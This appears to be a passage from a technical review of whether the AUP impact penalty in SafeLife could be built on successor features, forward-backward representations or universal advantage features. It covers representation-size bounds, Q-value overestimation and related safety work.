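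They also warn that it may be hard to learn accurate values from features that were learned separately. This applies to AUP, which finishes training its encoder before it starts training its value network. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), autoencoders are a common source of features in this field too. *TD-JEPA* (2025) trains the encoder and the successor features together. Joint training might make AUP's auxiliary values easier to learn, but it wouldn't guarantee that the encoder's output responds to green cells.

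*Forward-backward representations* are meant to cover every possible reward, not just weighted sums of chosen features. One network summarizes where each policy leads, another summarizes the states it might reach, and multiplying the two summaries gives the values. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact version needs summaries at least as long as the number of state-action pairs. In SafeLife, each summary would need at least nine billion numbers, as many as the table the networks were meant to replace. With any shorter summary, the optimal Q-values for some rewards have arbitrarily large errors.

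AUP needs only a few rewards, so this worst case may never arise. The simpler method that Zheng and colleagues recommend suits AUP less well. It learns values for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once, which made training far more stable and raised average performance on new tasks by 24% across ten control domains. An agent can choose good actions from these values if they rank the actions correctly. AUP also needs accurate differences in value between each action and the no-op, and these experiments don't measure that accuracy.

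In maze tasks, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a forward-backward method predicted higher Q-values when its dataset was smaller or of lower quality. Joint training probably covers the auxiliary goals poorly, so combining it with a forward-backward method could produce overestimates that vary from board to board.

Nobody appears to have built an impact penalty on any of these methods. The closest work may be *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which combines universal successor features with secondary safety controllers. The more recent *SUAF* (2026) proposes universal features for advantages, which are closer to what AUP needs because its penalty depends only on differences between actions.

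Designers could also do without auxiliary Q-functions altogether, as Overman and Bayati do with arbitrary scoring functions in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*.
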